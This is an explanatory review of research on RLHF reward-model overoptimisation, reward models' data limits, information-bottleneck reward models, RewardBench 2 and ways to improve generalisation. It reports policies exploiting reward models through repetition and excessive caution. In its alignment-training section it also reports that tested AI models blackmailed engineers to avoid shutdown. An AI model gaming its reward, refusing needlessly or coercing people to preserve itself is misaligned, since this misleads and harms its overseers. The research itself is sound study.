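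*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO is prone to overoptimisation even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. The formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted how often policies trained with DPO and similar methods won comparisons judged by GPT-4. Its typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for response length during training did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

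The relationship with the amount of data became clearer in 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a ceiling on the improvement that a set of comparisons can support:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, σ is the standard deviation of answer quality, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms inside the minimum sets the limit, so a developer gains nothing from collecting more comparisons if the policy must stay close to its start, or from letting the policy move further if there are few comparisons.

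The square root of a logarithm comes from picking the best of a set of random draws. The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above, so each further improvement requires many times more candidates. If p is 0.001, the ceiling is 3.3 standard deviations with 100,000 comparisons and 3.9 with a million. Ten times as much feedback therefore raises the ceiling by only 20%, and makes it worthwhile to raise K from 5.3 to 7.6.

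To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They measured the gains on 128 prompts that were not in the training data. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve, based on √(log M), explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on √M and 57.1% for one based on M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the results for this proxy show that returns diminish steeply but do not establish the exact formula. The trend also held when the team added noise that changed a third of the labels.

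The theory is too pessimistic about what a reward model can learn, because it assumes that the quality of one answer gives no information about the quality of any other. A real reward model learns features that many answers share, so the close fit is a little surprising. The team enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The improvement on new prompts may therefore have come from the variety of the prompts as much as from the number of judgements. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or by training a policy.

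Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, proved a more encouraging result under stronger assumptions. The gap between a policy's performance on the data it learned from and on new data shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the amount of data, so four times as much data halves the bound. The proof assumes that reward is a weighted sum of features and that the data cover those features adequately. Adequate coverage is the harder condition to meet when users send new kinds of prompt. For example, if the answers being compared never differed in whether they cited sources, no number of comparisons would be enough to estimate the value of a citation.

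### Reward models with an information bottleneck

One way to stop a reward model from relying on irrelevant features is to limit what it can remember about an answer. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, did this with InfoRM. It converts each text X into a compact internal description S, and computes the reward from S alone. Training maximises

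I(S; Y) − λ × I(X; S | Y)

where Y is the annotator's choice. The first term is the information in the description about which answer people chose. The second is everything else the description contains about the text, and the constant λ sets how heavily training penalises it. If length did not help to predict people's choices, the reward model would have a reason to discard it.

Miao and colleagues noticed that answers which exploited the reward model had unusual internal descriptions. They measured how unusual these were with the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the average answer in units of how much answers normally vary in each direction. If the starting model's answers typically vary by 100 words in length and by one in number of apologies, an answer with 100 extra words is one unit from the average, and an answer with five extra apologies is five units away. InfoRM's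 internal directions don't correspond to named features like these, but the calculation is the same. The team subtracted a penalty proportional to this distance from the reward. Unlike the usual KL penalty, it lets the policy change its wording freely as long as the internal description stays within the normal range.

The researchers trained the reward models and policies on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and tested some of the policies on prompts from other datasets. The table compares InfoRM and its distance penalty with an ordinary reward model and the KL penalty, with GPT-4 as the judge.

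| Starting model | AlpacaFarm prompts: win / tie / lose | PKU-SafeRLHF prompts: win / tie / lose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.5% / 37.1% / 17.4% | 47.3% / 40.1% / 12.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 65.9% / 22.1% / 12.0% | 49.3% / 27.5% / 23.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.2% / 34.9% / 16.9% | 35.5% / 43.9% / 20.6% |

The new method won more comparisons than it lost in every case, but the bottleneck alone was not enough. Without the distance penalty, the Qwen policy won 31.5% of comparisons on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and lost 35.5%.

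These are good results for familiar kinds of exploitation, such as repetition and excessive caution, but they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds, because GPT-4 identified the exploitative answers by looking for common patterns. The distance penalty may also discourage an answer that is unusual because it is very good. A bottleneck keeps whatever predicts the annotators' choices, so if annotators reward a confident tone, tone counts as relevant and the reward model will retain it.

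### RLHF and supervised training on unfamiliar requests

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compares RLHF with imitating good answers, which none of the experiments above does. (The lead author is not the Kirk who led the PRISM project.) Using LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, the paper tests a model trained only on demonstrations, the same model after RLHF, and best-of-16 sampling from the demonstration-only model. GPT-4 judged the answers from each against reference answers.

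The models learned to summarise from Reddit posts and were then tested on news articles. All of them did worse on the news, by similar amounts. RLHF still beat supervised training on both kinds of text, so its benefit carried over, but it did not make the model less sensitive to the change.

The reward model's ability to recognise a good summary carried over from Reddit posts to news articles better than the policies' ability to write one. The reward model predicted 75.8% of people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts and 71.6% for news articles, where annotators also agreed less with each other. Best-of-16 sampling, in which the reward model picks from 16 summaries written by the supervised model, lost about as much quality on news as the supervised model alone. The loss should have been larger if the reward model had also become much worse at choosing.

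The team tested instruction following on two sets of requests that differed from the training data. The easier test, AlpacaEval, combined requests from several public collections, and quality fell by about the same amount with every method. The harder test used requests with several steps that often built on each other, and RLHF lost much less quality on it than supervised training did. This difference cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, because the RLHF models had also learned from comparisons that the supervised models never received.

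The improvement came with a loss of variety. The team had each summarisation model write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning, though no less likely to contradict each other. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. A stronger KL penalty reduced both quality and variety, even though it keeps the policy closer to the supervised model.

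A user who wants one good summary may not mind if a policy keeps producing nearly the same answer, but a novelist asking for 16 plots would. The lack of variety also matters for later feedback, because annotators can learn little about the policy's alternatives from nearly identical answers.

### Benchmarks with unseen prompts

Training a policy to test a reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers use benchmarks that check whether the reward model prefers correct answers to incorrect ones. A high score is poor evidence of generalisation if the prompts also appear in public training data or in the tests that developers later use for the policy. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) therefore built most of *RewardBench 2* from unpublished requests by chatbot users. It has 1,865 prompts covering facts, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several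 equally good answers.

Reward models scored about 20 points lower on the new test than on the original RewardBench. Most of that drop could come from the format, because the original gave two answers to choose between and the new test usually gives one right answer and three wrong ones. If a reward model prefers the right answer to any given wrong one 90% of the time, and the three comparisons are independent, it will rank the right answer first only 0.9³ = 73% of the time. So the drop doesn't measure how badly reward models handle new prompts.

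The scores differ greatly between skills. The best reward model in the 2025 results, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, averaged 84.1%. It was right 98.4% of the time when spotting answers that strayed from the question, but only 66.3% when checking whether answers followed precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter.

A reward model benchmark is useful to a developer if its scores predict the quality of the resulting policy. Malik and colleagues tested this with 113 reward models, using each to pick the answer it scored highest out of 16 to questions in mathematics, programming and other subjects. The models' average benchmark scores had a linear correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked.

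The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning. The team trained policies with 17 of the reward models, starting from a model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good policies, close to the 60.3 that DPO had reached with the same preference data. But some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. These had been trained from a different language model than the policy, or on different prompts than those used in reinforcement learning.

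A general benchmark cannot detect this mismatch, because its answers come from 20 other models rather than the policy being trained. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the method behind a high-scoring reward model to their own model and prompts, instead of using that reward model as it is.

An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), similarly found that among the top reward models of the time, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the quality of policies after RLHF. Developers may have been choosing reward models for their benchmark scores, which would be overoptimisation by people instead of by a training program. Malik and colleagues also saw a hint of this, since the old and new scores matched less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own, which they had not tuned to either benchmark.

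### Harder tasks than people can judge

If people can judge only easy tasks, a developer has to hope that the model applies the same standards to hard ones. That depends partly on whether the hard tasks require anything new. A long calculation may consist of the same steps as a short one, so a reward model that learned to check each step could check both. Small errors would still accumulate, as they did for the robot assembling a box. A checker that is right about each step 99% of the time would get every step right in only 37% of hundred-step calculations. Evaluating a research plan may also require a kind of judgement that easy examples never did, such as whether the question is worth asking.

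In the experiment by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, training on simpler requests carried over to more complicated, multi-step instructions. This is encouraging, but GPT-4 could still judge the results, so the experiment did not test tasks beyond the judge's ability. OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments came closer to testing such tasks, and the approach worked fairly well on standard language tasks but poorly on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

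A direct test would use problems with reliable answer keys. The developer would train a model on annotators' judgments of the easy problems, then measure its accuracy on the hard ones. Comparing it with a second model, trained on correct labels for the hard problems, would show how much accuracy was lost by training only on easy ones. This experiment is possible in mathematics and programming, but feedback matters least there because computers can check the answers. For a legal strategy or a medical plan, there may be no answer key that developers could use to detect that the model had learned the wrong standard.

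### Evidence from alignment training

Developers also train models to behave ethically in situations the training did not cover, with mixed success. Anthropic found that AI models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in tests built on fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training that reduced this behaviour in older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour in the tests to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the tests improved test scores but not the results of separate audits.

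The study does not isolate the effect of human feedback, because a model can learn how to behave from stories and documents without anyone judging its answers. It does show that a good score on cases close to the training data is weak evidence of how a model will perform on other cases, and the same is true of a reward model.

### Three remedies

Fresh feedback is the most direct remedy when the policy's outputs have changed. The developer pauses, asks people about the policy's current answers, fits a new reward model and continues. The formula for reinforcement learning gives an estimate of the benefit. If the policy covers a distance d in k equal rounds, each round contributes (d/k) × (a − b × log(d/k)), and the total is

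gold score = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

The extra rounds therefore add b × d × log k. With b at 0.25 and d at 4, four rounds add about 1.4 points compared with one. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, neither of which Gao and colleagues tested. It must also fail at some point, because it implies that the score could rise without limit as the rounds become shorter. Still, the predicted gain from fresh feedback agrees with the Apertus experiments, in which preferences between the model's current answers helped far more than preferences between older ones. Fresh feedback does little for hard tasks, because the same judges will miss the same errors.

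More feedback on familiar cases may not help a system handle new prompts or surroundings. Suppose a robot can take a short, dry route or a long, wet one, and its owner always prefers the first. The owner may care about distance, dryness or both. Seeing the same choice a thousand times would not settle which, but seeing one choice in a house where the short route is wet would. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave this kind of ambiguity. Their teaching algorithm first picks environments that rule out different reward functions, then picks the most useful feedback within each. In simulations, robots taught this way came closer to the best possible behaviour in new environments than robots that received the same amount of feedback spread evenly.

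For a language model, the equivalent is to vary the prompts and design pairs of answers that separate the possible reasons for a preference. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a reward model's judgement of a new answer as a chain of inferences that starts from answers people compared, passes through similar answers, and becomes less certain with each step. They shortened these chains by generating answers as a tree, in which several answers share an opening and then branch. Policies trained on comparisons between such answers won 65% of the time on average against other methods in three language tasks. The method needs no additional judgements because it changes only how the developer generates the answers. It does not add feedback on subjects missing from the prompts, such as law when all the prompts are about cooking.

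Annotators can settle the same ambiguity without another environment by giving reasons. One who writes "this one gives the correct dose" has ruled out length as the explanation. In Ye and Benton's experiments, a reward model that learned from written assessments also resisted overoptimisation for longer than one that learned from scores alone. The success of training Claude to advise on dilemmas suggests that reasoning about a choice may carry over better than examples of the choice itself, though the training differed in other ways too. But people can sincerely explain a preference by something that did not cause it, and a model that learns this false reason will apply it to prompts for which nobody has compared answers.
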